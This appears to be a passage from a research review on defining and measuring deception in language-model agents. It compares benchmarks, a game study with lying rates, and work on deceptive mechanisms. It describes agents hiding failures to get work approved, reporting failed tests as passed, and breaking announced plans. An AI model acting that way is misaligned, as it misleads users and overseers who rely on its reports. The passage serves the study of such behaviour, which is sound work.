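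| Case | Causal games | *AgentDecept* | *DecepEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent passes on a false result from a broken tool it had no reason to doubt | No | No | No |
| An agent misreads its own log and reports that a failed test passed | No | Yes | No |
| An agent hides a failure to get its work approved, but the user checks and isn't fooled | No | Yes | Yes |

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests models on software tasks, also differs from *AgentDecept* on what counts as deception. In some of its tasks, the user openly asks for help deceiving someone, and the benchmark counts a model that helps as deceptive. The model may deserve criticism, but *AgentDecept*'s definition wouldn't cover this case because the model hasn't misled the user. In its other tasks, *SWE-DeceptionBench* reports hallucinations and failures of ability separately from deception.

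The definition of lying can also change the reported rate. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had language models announce their next move in a game about shared resources, and counted a lie whenever the next action didn't match. The rate was 44 per cent when the rules didn't permit lying and 65 per cent when they did. But in the philosophers' sense, a mismatch is a lie only if the agent didn't intend to make the move when it announced it. Some agents may have changed their plans afterwards, so the share of real lies could be well below 44 per cent.

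Other researchers have tried to measure belief and intention indirectly. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) asks a model a hard question and then an easier one that depends on the same fact, and treats conflicting answers as a sign of deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models how likely their answer is to be true and how firmly they could defend it, but acknowledges that such reports don't establish what a model believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares several measures of deception with people's judgments. Its own measure, "belief misalignment", matched those judgments better than four earlier measures did, and training models to reduce it significantly reduced deception.

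A false report of a passed test does the same immediate damage whatever the agent intended, but intent matters for predicting what the agent will do next. If the agent misread a log, a clearer log may fix the problem, but an agent that misleads people because it benefits will probably do so again whenever it would benefit.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this difference in two families of models, using guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour that looked deceptive lacked the mechanism people would suspect. For example, a model that is supposed to have chosen a secret number may never have chosen one, so its later claim about the number doesn't hide anything. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model preferred a deceptive answer. This effect is close to the intention condition in the causal-game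 definition and is better evidence of deception than a false statement alone. Shkolnikov adds that even such a mechanism wouldn't show that the deception was the model's own doing, since its objective or strategy may have come from elsewhere.
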